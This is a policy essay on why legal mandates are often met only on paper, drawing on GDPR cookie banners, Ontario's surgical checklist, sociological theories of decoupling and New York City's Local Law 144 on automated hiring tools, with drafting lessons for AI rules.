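# Why legal mandates often leave practice unchanged, and how to write AI rules that change it

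## What it means for a rule to be absorbed

A mandate is a binding requirement, set by a statute, a regulation or a court settlement, that is meant to change what organisations do. Often the organisations change only what they publish, file or display. Cookie consent in Europe is a familiar case. European law requires a website to get a visitor's consent before it stores tracking files, known as cookies, on the visitor's device. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, scanned about 254,000 popular websites in 31 countries in late summer 2024. They found a consent banner on 67% of them, but only 15% of those banners met minimal legal conditions. The rest failed mostly because they had no button for refusing.

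An organisation absorbs a mandate when it formally meets the requirement, or lawfully avoids it, without changing the conduct that the mandate was meant to change. For example, if a safety law covers firms with fifty or more employees, a firm can lawfully avoid it by stopping hiring at forty-nine, which leaves its workers no safer than before. Safety rules for developers of advanced AI could also be absorbed, because a company can usually produce a document more easily than it can change how it works.

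The most common form of absorption is paper compliance, which means producing the document, notice or button that a rule requires without changing the underlying conduct. American prosecutors encounter it when they decide whether to charge a company, because they consider, among other things, its compliance programme: the internal rules, training and controls that should prevent wrongdoing. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors weigh whether the programme was adequate and effective both when the offence occurred and when they decide whether to charge. A summary of the guidance on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, lists three tests: whether the programme is well designed, whether it is implemented in earnest and whether it works in practice. The summary contrasts a working programme with a mere "paper program".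 A well-written manual might satisfy a prosecutor that a programme is well designed, but it is not evidence of what employees do.

The classic account of this idea is a 1910 article by the American jurist Roscoe Pound, which distinguished "law in books", the rules that supposedly govern people's dealings, from "law in action", the rules that really do. *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, Decoux's French translation of the article, includes the example of divorce. The law forbade couples to divorce by agreement, so they divided their property privately, one spouse accused the other of cruelty, and the court granted the divorce. Pound wrote mainly about judges and juries, whereas absorption concerns the people and organisations that a mandate addresses.

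Those couples were probably better off for the pretence. Calling a rule absorbed describes how it relates to practice, not whether it should have worked. But it requires a view of what the rule was for, which can be hard to establish. Studies of the gap between law and practice flourished in the United States in the 1970s, and by the 1980s critics were objecting that scholars assumed they knew a law's aims. The objection is partly justified. A fair cookie banner that everybody accepts succeeds if the aim is to let visitors decide for themselves, but fails if the aim is less tracking. Drafters can avoid much of this difficulty by stating in the rule what conduct should change.

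### Four things a rule can change

It helps to distinguish four things a rule might change. The document is whatever the organisation has to produce, such as a report, a form or a button on a screen. Conduct is how the organisation does its ordinary work. Choices are made by the people the rule protects, such as patients, tenants or website visitors, who may or may not act differently once they have the information or option the rule gives them. The outcome is the result lawmakers wanted, such as fewer deaths or lower prices.

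Not every rule needs all four. A cap on a factory's emissions can clean up a river without any resident choosing anything. A rule that the factory must publish its emissions depends much more on people's choices, because publishing the figures helps the river only if somebody reacts to them or the factory's managers fear that somebody will.

Environmental regulators already make part of this division. Mazur's *Outcome Performance Measures of Environmental Compliance Assurance*, a review of practice in ten OECD countries, classes changes in regulated firms' behaviour as intermediate outcomes and changes in environmental conditions as final outcomes. Documents should be a separate level below both. They are easy to count, so figures about them tend to be available first, and an official under pressure to show results will be tempted to stop there.

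### An example from the operating theatre

In July 2010 the health ministry of Ontario, Canada, began requiring public reports on how faithfully hospitals used a surgical safety checklist. Healthy Debate (2015) describes the policy as essentially a mandate to use the checklist. In the standard version, which the World Health Organization issued in 2008, the operating team goes through a short series of checks together, such as introducing themselves and confirming the patient's identity and the planned operation. A 2009 study had reported large improvements in surgical safety with the checklist.

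The policy succeeded on paper. Hospitals reported compliance of 92% to 100%. More than a decade later, in the first half of 2023, the province's completion rate was still 99.2%, according to Health Quality Ontario's *Surgical Safety Checklist*.

*Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell only slightly, from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*. Neither change was statistically significant.

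Those numbers are consistent with a modest benefit. With about 108,000 operations in each period and a death rate near 0.7%, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a difference of no more than 0.07 percentage points in 19 of 20 comparisons. The observed fall of 0.06 points could therefore be noise, or a real reduction of about one death in twelve that the study was slightly too small to confirm. A gain as large as the 2009 study had led people to expect is much harder to reconcile with the data, at least for the checklist as Ontario's hospitals used it.

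Patients' choices are unlikely to have changed much either. Public reporting might in principle steer people towards hospitals with better records, but a provincial average of 99.2% gives them little basis for choosing. A few hospitals do report lower figures, such as 77.0% at the University of Ottawa Heart Institute. Even there, the indicator measures only the share of operations with a completed checklist, so patients cannot tell from it whether the team stopped and talked or somebody ticked the boxes afterwards.

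That leaves what teams did in the operating theatre, which nobody had observed. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial accompanying the study, and The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes its central passage. In Leape's view, complications fall when teams carry out the actions on the list, and ticking the boxes does nothing by itself. If the form is compulsory, whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. Leape concluded that the checklist had probably gone unused in many operations, and that real compliance was far below the reported 98%. This is a plausible inference by an experienced observer, but Leape had no direct observations of Ontario's operating theatres.

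### Defiance, failure and delay

The Ontario results fit absorption. They also fit other explanations, and a regulator who picks the wrong one will apply the wrong remedy.

Open defiance is the easiest to distinguish from absorption in principle, because the organisation breaks the rule and makes no serious attempt to appear to comply. Pound's article describes a case that comes close. According to the textbooks of the time, the law protected prisoners from interrogation before trial, but police officers routinely questioned poor suspects, sometimes using hunger or torture. They did so under a show of legal authority, so this was not pure defiance.

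Most of the failing cookie banners are near the same line between breaking a rule and satisfying it. A site that tracks visitors and gives them no way to refuse is in breach, whatever it displays. When a practice breaks the rule, officials can enforce the existing text. ICO (2025), the British data protection regulator, reports that "reject" options became more common on banners after it took action. But when a practice satisfies the rule, inspectors have no breach to report, so somebody has to redraft the text to change the practice.

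A rule can also change conduct and still miss its goal. If every surgical team in Ontario had run the checklist faithfully and patients had still died at the same rate, the theory that the checklist saves lives would be wrong, and monitoring surgeons more closely would not help. Mortality figures cannot show whether teams skipped the checklist or used it without benefit. A commentary on the blog The Incidental Economist compares the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

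Defenders of the checklist point to Scotland, where surgical death rates had been flat for three years before the programme, fell by an average of 0.06 points a year in the three years after full implementation, and ended below 0.5%. Jason Leitch, then clinical director of Scotland's health service, argued in Global News' *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont., study suggests* that the checklist was sound but Ontario had implemented it badly. However, Scotland's programme combined checklists with other measures, so the fall can't be attributed to the checklist alone, and Scottish death rates are no evidence of how Canadian surgeons behaved. Absorption still seems the likelier explanation for Ontario's result, though the evidence is circumstantial. Ontario's self-reported compliance was near perfect, but no observer checked it, and its results were disappointing while Scotland's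 more thorough effort coincided with better ones.

Or the rule may need more time. Three months is a short trial for a practice that requires surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses to talk to one another differently, and Scotland's improvement took years. Cookie banners also changed slowly. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) found an option to reject on 2.94% of tracked banners in 2018 and 30.66% in 2024, both lower-bound estimates. An evaluation that ended after a year would have missed most of the change.

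Leape worried instead that Ontario had acted too soon. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* quotes the editorial's advice that regulation works best once a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm. That is probably good advice for securing compliance, but a regulator who waits until nearly everyone follows a practice will have little left to change.

Asking for more time is also the easiest way to defend a rule that organisations have already absorbed. A drafter can limit this argument in advance by writing down which conduct should change, by how much and by what date. Fewer than half of OECD member countries build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*.

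### Defaults and expected penalties

Old conduct often survives a new rule partly because of defaults. A default is what happens if nobody makes a choice. For example, a cookie banner with a box already ticked in favour of advertising makes tracking the default, though European law does not accept such a box as consent. A company required to offer a choice can absorb the rule by keeping its old practice as the default and relying on most people to do nothing.

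The expected penalty is the probability that an authority will catch and punish a breach, multiplied by the size of the punishment. If a breach carries a fine of €1 million and the chance of incurring it is one in 200, the expected penalty is €5,000. A company that earns €50,000 from the practice has a financial reason to continue. But the company acts on its own estimate of the odds, which can be wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, became enforceable in 2018. Nouwens and colleagues explain that it barely altered what websites had to do about cookies, because earlier law already required consent. It did change the consequences of a breach, and websites hurried to install banners, probably out of fear of fines, although regulators took little action over online tracking in the years that followed.

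Raising fines does little to influence an organisation that meets the letter of a rule or lawfully stays outside it, because its expected penalty is close to zero however large the fine. Much therefore depends on how the rule is drafted. Drafters of a mandate, whether for hospitals or for AI developers, have to work out how organisations are likely to respond, and then decide whom the mandate covers, whether it requires disclosure or sets limits, what the default will be, what alternatives people will have, how regulators will enforce it, and how anyone will measure whether practice has changed.

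## Predicting how an organisation will absorb a rule

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work "decoupling". Since the 1970s they have proposed several explanations for it. Each implies that some conditions make the gap more likely, so a drafter can use the explanations to make forecasts.

### Structures adopted for legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposes that organisations adopt departments, job titles and written procedures partly for legitimacy, because courts, funders and the public regard an organisation that has them as properly run. The conventional account, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, is that organisations have these structures because complicated work needs coordination. Meyer and Rowan noted that much research contradicted this account, repeatedly finding organisations whose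 staff broke the rules and whose evaluations were too vague to coordinate anything.

Their simplest example is the No Smoking sign. It is meant to stop people smoking, but it also has legal status, and an organisation needs it to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

Meyer and Rowan saw two obstacles to making an organisation's daily work match its formal structure. General rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different authorities conflict. An organisation that checked itself closely would mostly document its own inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organisations to minimise inspection, leave the work to professionals' discretion and state goals that are easy to satisfy. A hospital, for example, undertakes to treat patients rather than cure them. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments tend to accept credentials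 at face value, because that gives them a more stable relationship with the organisation than inspection would.

The theory predicts the widest gaps between rules and practice where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect a car and condemn it, but that legal action cannot so easily discredit a high-school graduate. Outsiders currently have similar trouble judging a developer's assessment of an AI model's risks.

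The 1977 article offered examples rather than data. Later studies documented the decoupling of policy from practice, but found that the reasons for it varied. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, examined large American corporations that were under pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that they controlled their managers. Some adopted share buyback programmes and carried them out, while others adopted programmes that remained largely symbolic. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, conducted 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without anyone planning it. A gap between policy and practice is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and a drafter will learn more by asking how easily outsiders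 can see the work than by asking whether the organisation is sincere.

### Laws whose meaning the regulated firms supply

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when a law is unclear. According to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to the work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, Edelman's 1992 article used the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as its case. The act prohibited discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure compliance.

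Waldman (2022), in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, describes Edelman's account of how lawyers and compliance staff put an obligation to produce equality at work into terms that personnel departments understood. It became an obligation to have anti-discrimination policies, diversity officers and appeals processes. Companies then pointed to those procedures when employees accused them of discrimination. Federal judges accepted the procedures as evidence of compliance, and later deferred to companies about what the law required. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, use the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which organisations' own structures shape judges' idea of what compliance is. Edelman (2016) expanded the argument into a book, *Working Law*, which includes a chapter on courts' deference to symbolic compliance, a term that means much the same as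 paper compliance.

If Edelman is right, organisations will increasingly absorb a mandate without changing practice wherever it is vague and officials judge compliance by the firm's own procedures. It is safer for drafters to define the required result precisely and to stop officials from treating a procedure as proof of that result. Defining the procedure precisely is not enough, because a firm can meet a requirement to publish an annual policy without changing anything else.

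Waldman thinks that privacy law has gone the same way. Employees who complete privacy impact assessments, which document the risks of using personal data, get used to thinking of privacy law as paperwork. People who click through consent notices come to see privacy as their own job. Waldman counted eleven proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in the US Congress in about four years, plus 39 bills in 28 states. Most combined individual rights with internal compliance procedures, and Waldman thinks lawmakers were codifying habits that industry and regulators already had. Other scholars think lawmakers were following the example of Europe's data protection regulation and California's privacy law. Waldman answers that some of the practices are older than either law.

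Habit and imitation would both produce similar bills, so the similarity doesn't show which is responsible. Either way, a legislator who copies current compliance practice into a new statute risks making the absorbed version of the old rule compulsory.

### Policies carried out to no effect

Decoupling usually refers to a failure to carry out a policy. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that a different gap, between means and ends, has become more common and more consequential. In these cases the organisation carries out the policy, but the link between the policy and its goal is weak or unknown. Ontario's surgical checklist could be an example, if operating teams used it faithfully.

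Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, studied both gaps by interviewing the leaders of 200 randomly selected nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, about half of which had budgets under $200,000 a year. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first one, and funders often required a plan. Some nonprofits lacked the will or the capacity to act on their plan. Others planned routinely but struggled to connect planning with their mission.

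Bromley and Powell warn that monitoring policies of this kind makes an organisation's internal structure increasingly complex, keeps it in perpetual reform and diverts resources from its core goals. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, an article on voluntary sustainability standards, places the problem mainly in fields where practices, causes and results are hard to understand. In such fields, drafters should be slow to prescribe detailed procedures that nobody has shown to work.

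Most of this theory assumes that lawmakers want a rule to achieve its stated aim. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions that assumption. If a rule's sponsors wanted only to look active, organisations can easily absorb it without changing what they do, because nobody in authority will mind.

### A test in 708 American workplaces

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tests whether the form of a compliance measure matters. It uses the annual reports that larger American employers must file with the federal government on the race and sex of their staff. The researchers combined these reports for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with interviews about when each workplace had adopted any of seven equality programmes. They then compared the make-up of management in the same workplace with and without each programme,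 adjusting for national trends and for changes in factors such as workplace size and the local labour force.

Three of the programmes made somebody responsible for progress: affirmative action plans, which set annual goals for the representation of women and minorities; committees with members from several departments; and full-time diversity staff. Training and diversity evaluations were meant to change managers' behaviour. Networking and mentoring programmes were meant to reduce the isolation of women and minority employees.

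The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed once a programme was in place. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Training for managers | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
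| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

An employer could cite any of these in court as a sign of good faith, but only committees and full-time staff were followed by gains for all three groups. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had training, 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. Employers may have preferred training partly because it leaves managers' decisions alone. Cost does not explain the preference, since training can be expensive and a committee needs no extra staff or consultants.

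Training had better results where somebody was already responsible for affirmative action. Employers with federal contracts had to put a staff member in charge of their affirmative action programme and give that person authority, resources and access to top management. Among these contractors, the odds after training were about 11% higher for white women and 9% higher for Black men. Among other employers, they were about 9% lower for white women and 11% lower for Black women.

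Becoming a contractor, and so falling under the federal order, did not by itself raise the share of women or Black people in management. But after a federal compliance review, which 32% of the contractors went through, the odds of being in management rose by about 8% for both white women and Black men.

This study was observational, so an employer that became serious about equality in a particular year might have both set up a committee and promoted more women for that reason. To test for this, Kalev and colleagues added markers for the years just before each adoption, and repeated the analysis on only the workplaces that eventually adopted each programme. The results held, but they were modest in absolute terms, with a committee raising the share of managers who were Black women from 1.4% to 1.8%. The federal reports put all managers above first-line supervisors in one category, so they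 cannot show who reached the executive ranks.

### The firm's choice as arithmetic

Whether a particular firm chooses paper compliance depends partly on money, and a simple inequality captures that part. Let G be what the firm gains each year from the old practice, K the yearly cost of paper compliance, C the yearly cost of real change, p the probability of punishment for complying only on paper, and F the size of the punishment. A firm that complies on paper ends the year with G − K − pF. A firm that really changes gives up the old gain and ends with −C. Paper compliance pays better when G − K − pF is greater than −C, which rearranges to:

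G + C > K + pF

The left side is what the firm saves by complying only on paper, and the right side is what that costs, including the expected penalty, pF.

Suppose a firm earns €400,000 a year from a practice, and a replacement would cost €150,000 a year. The paperwork costs €30,000. The firm has a 2% chance of incurring a €5 million fine, so the expected penalty is €100,000. Paper compliance therefore saves €550,000 and costs €130,000. The next table changes one term at a time, with all sums in thousands of euros.

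| Design feature | Term it moves | G + C | K + pF | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | none | 550 | 130 | Paper, by 420 |
| Paperwork that is harder to fake | K rises to 90 | 550 | 190 | Paper, by 360 |
| A fine twice as large | F rises to 10,000 | 550 | 230 | Paper, by 320 |
| A tested, ready-made replacement | C falls to 50 | 450 | 130 | Paper, by 320 |
| A default that moves most customers off the old practice | G falls to 100 | 250 | 130 | Paper, by 120 |
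| Inspectors who can judge conduct | p rises to 12% | 550 | 630 | Real change, by 80 |

Doubling the fine does little, because the firm multiplies it by a small probability, p. p is the chance that an inspector visits, multiplied by the chance that an inspector who finds only paper compliance can treat it as a breach. If inspectors visit one firm in five and can treat paper compliance as a breach one time in ten, p is 2%. If a redrafted rule lets them do so six times in ten, p rises to 12%, with no more inspectors and no larger fine.

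Smaller changes can be enough in combination. If G falls to €100,000, C falls to €50,000 and p rises to only 4%, real change is the better option by €80,000, but all three changes are needed.

Requiring more paperwork helps only if it costs more to fake than to produce honestly. If firms that have really changed must spend as much on the forms as firms that are pretending, the costs of real and fake compliance rise equally and the difference between them stays the same. Logs that the work generates anyway are therefore a better choice than a special report.

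The other drafting decisions change the same terms. Giving customers a usable alternative lowers G, because some of them will use it. A limit on conduct raises p, since a firm cannot satisfy it with a document alone, and good measurement raises p by giving inspectors evidence. Scope works differently, because a firm that can take itself outside the rule pays neither K nor pF, so it will leave if leaving is cheap.

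The inequality omits a good deal. K may even be negative if an impressive policy makes investors or judges think better of the firm, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. Edelman's work suggests that p falls as courts come to accept the paperwork. The legal department may also pay K while a product team would pay C, so that nobody compares the two. This may be one reason it helps to make a particular person or committee responsible.

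### Five routes and their warning signs

A firm can decide that a rule does not cover it, as an employer in New York City may do by treating its hiring software as only an aid to human recruiters. This is easiest when the rule's scope depends on how the firm describes its own activities. The regulator should check whether far fewer organisations report being covered than it estimated, or whether firms cluster just under a size threshold.

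An organisation can meet the form of a rule without achieving its purpose. Ontario's hospitals probably did this with the surgical checklist, and a seller does it by disclosing a fee in a document that few buyers read. The obvious sign is near-perfect compliance figures with unchanged results. Another is a set of risk assessments that never led anyone to cancel or alter a plan.

Some firms pass the burden to users, as websites do when they make visitors refuse tracking on every site. Waldman considers this a basic weakness of privacy laws built on individual rights, because individuals cannot manage a structural problem one choice at a time. A drafter should be suspicious when a protection works only if people keep repeating a small chore, and when nearly everyone ends up with the option that suits the firm.

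A firm may also move the charge elsewhere. When a settlement barred American estate agents from advertising a buyer's agent's commission in shared listing databases, they could still offer it by telephone. The regulated item shrinks or disappears while the customer's total cost stays the same, so an evaluator who tracks only the regulated item will report success.

Finally, firms can buy a compliance product, such as a ready-made cookie banner from a consent management platform. Meyer and Rowan foresaw something like this when they wrote that the building blocks of formal organisation lie around, ready for anyone to assemble. Identical wording across unrelated firms soon after a rule takes effect is a sign that they have bought such a product, especially if the staff who do the regulated work cannot say what changed. A good product lowers C as well as K, but the vendor's customers are the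 regulated firms, and many of them will prefer the product that disturbs their business least.

### Symbols that become real

Defenders of symbolic measures reply that a policy adopted for show can change practice later. For example, a company may appoint an equality officer to satisfy a court, and the officer may take the job seriously. Meyer and Rowan similarly denied that the confidence that ceremonies create is fraudulent, and thought it might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

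The best evidence again comes from American employers. Kalev and colleagues describe Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors with affirmative action plans. The contractors' hiring goals were far too optimistic and virtually no employer met them, yet the goals had positive effects for white women, Black women and Black men. Research by Edelman and a colleague found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but they expanded recruitment programmes, which did increase it. The slow spread of reject buttons on cookie banners also fits the reply, although action by regulators may explain it.

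None of this shows that symbolic measures become more effective over time. Kalev and colleagues averaged each programme's effect over all the years it existed, and their findings did not change when they measured results up to four years later instead of one. They also found no evidence that programmes worked better in some decades than others. Training helped mainly where somebody was already responsible for the result.

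That suggests a more limited reply, that a formal measure can change practice if it gives a particular person or group the power to act. The American order for federal contractors required that the official in charge have authority, resources and the support of top management. A drafter can borrow that clause even when the rest of a rule has to begin as paperwork.

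## Defining who is covered, as in New York City's law on hiring software

A drafter's first decision is whom the rule covers. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, leaves much of that decision to employers, who don't have to tell anybody what they decided. Two research teams have studied the law since the city began enforcing it in July 2023, and neither could determine how many employers it covers.

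### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The council defined the term broadly, as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. But the output must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the council did not explain how much assistance is substantial.

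New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined who is covered in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that treats the output as one of several equal considerations is not covered.

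Suppose an employer bases its hiring decisions 40% on the software's score, 30% on a reading of the CV and 30% on an interview. The law applies. If the employer raises the score's weight to 49% and gives the interview the other 51%, the law no longer applies, although the software has more influence than before. The rule does not require employers to record these weights, so the only evidence is usually the employer's own account of how it hires.

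Coverage also depends on the stage of hiring. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that the law covers early screening but not searching a bank of CVs or inviting people to apply, because at that point nobody has applied for a particular job.

A covered employer must commission the audit every year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the department does not approve auditors. The employer must post a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool on its website. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

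The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. There is no penalty for a bad audit result. The department confirms in its answers that the law does not require any particular action in response to one, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio. For software that selects candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. A small example with invented numbers:

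| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 42 | 42% | 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84 |

If the software gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

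American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is just above 0.8. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

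The figures could be too low or too high. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers emailed to applicants. The researchers had also added employers whose audits they already knew about to the sampling pool, which probably raised the share with a report.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible report may not use such software, or may use it and have decided, rightly or wrongly, that it falls outside the definition. Other employers may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping an unfavourable result private. The students may also have missed a report that was posted. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one.

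The compliance rate is the share of covered employers that posted an audit, but the study's data don't show how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if it covered 20 of them, but 9% if it covered 200.

The researchers also contacted employers by email through Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city, so the law changed some conduct. Several others had posted statements that they did not rely solely on software. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also applies when a score is one of several factors but carries the most weight.

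Employers with poor results also have a motive to decide that they are exempt. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a federal case could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The published reports are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general, though this doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results.

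### What the published audits measured

Even an employer that accepts that the law applies to it may publish very little about its own hiring, because the rule lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same product. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. In 16% of the reports, the auditor had used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some of those test scores came from a random number generator.

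In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share is much higher than nine ratios in 386 because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low.

Missing information makes the ratios even less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. In the example above, the software might also have assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women whom it rejected, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If all 20 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 62 out of 120 and the ratio about 1.03.

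Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, where every missing applicant belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Researchers found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year the tool remains in use. The other employers may have stopped using the software, changed how much weight they give it or ignored the deadline. Null compliance therefore occurs even among employers that once acknowledged the law applied to them.

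### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

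The choice of companies matters as much as the discrepancy. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that carries out such audits.) The department had therefore examined only employers that had already published an audit, so an employer that had privately decided it was exempt would not have been reviewed.

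The department received only two complaints in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because the department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants who received no notice will seldom know.

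The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But employers decide privately whether the law covers them, so the department would be unlikely to see such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints or to research why it received so few complaints.

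Since then, there have been signs of a tougher approach. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, had told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Her successor, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports a larger budget and staff, and advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use.

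New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. None of these steps changes the test for who is covered. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, has the 2023 rule and a complaint form but no register of audits.

### The case for letting employers decide

Regulators commonly let firms judge whether a rule applies to them, and there are good reasons to do so here. Employers know how their recruiters use a score, while the department doesn't and, by its commissioner's account, lacked the expertise to find out.

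A broad definition would also burden employers that need software to handle the number of applications they receive. DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* includes a public comment on the draft rule from the hospital group NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. It objected that a ten-day wait would delay urgent hiring. The department's later guidance mostly resolves this problem, because one standing notice on a website is enough for every job advertised afterwards, but employers would still have to pay for the audit.

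Another commenter pointed out that nobody audits human recruiters, who may glance at a CV for ten seconds. If the law makes hiring software expensive, employers may go back to methods that are no fairer and much harder to check. The narrow definition also gives employers a reason to keep people in charge of hiring, which many supporters of the law would welcome.

This last argument is stronger when recruiters weigh the software's score against other evidence, because an employer that leaves the law's scope has then made the change the definition encourages. An employer whose recruiters approve whatever the software recommends has only described its process differently. At present, outsiders can't tell which of these an employer has done.

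### Drafting the scope

Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by the software's purpose, so that it covers any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This stops employers from judging for themselves whether the law applies, but it also requires audits from employers whose software barely affects hiring. A numerical threshold would be simpler, and some AI safety laws have one based on the computing power used to train a model, but there is no similarly easy way to measure a score's influence on a recruiter.

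A drafter could instead use a broad definition for an inexpensive reporting duty and a narrow one for the costly audit. Every employer that scores or ranks applicants with software would report this to the regulator. Those that meet the narrow definition would commission an audit. The rest would file a short declaration of why they fall outside it, naming the product, explaining how recruiters use its output and naming the manager responsible for the statement. Employers would still judge for themselves whether they need an audit, but the regulator would know how many use such software, and a false declaration would be a breach that an inspector could prove.

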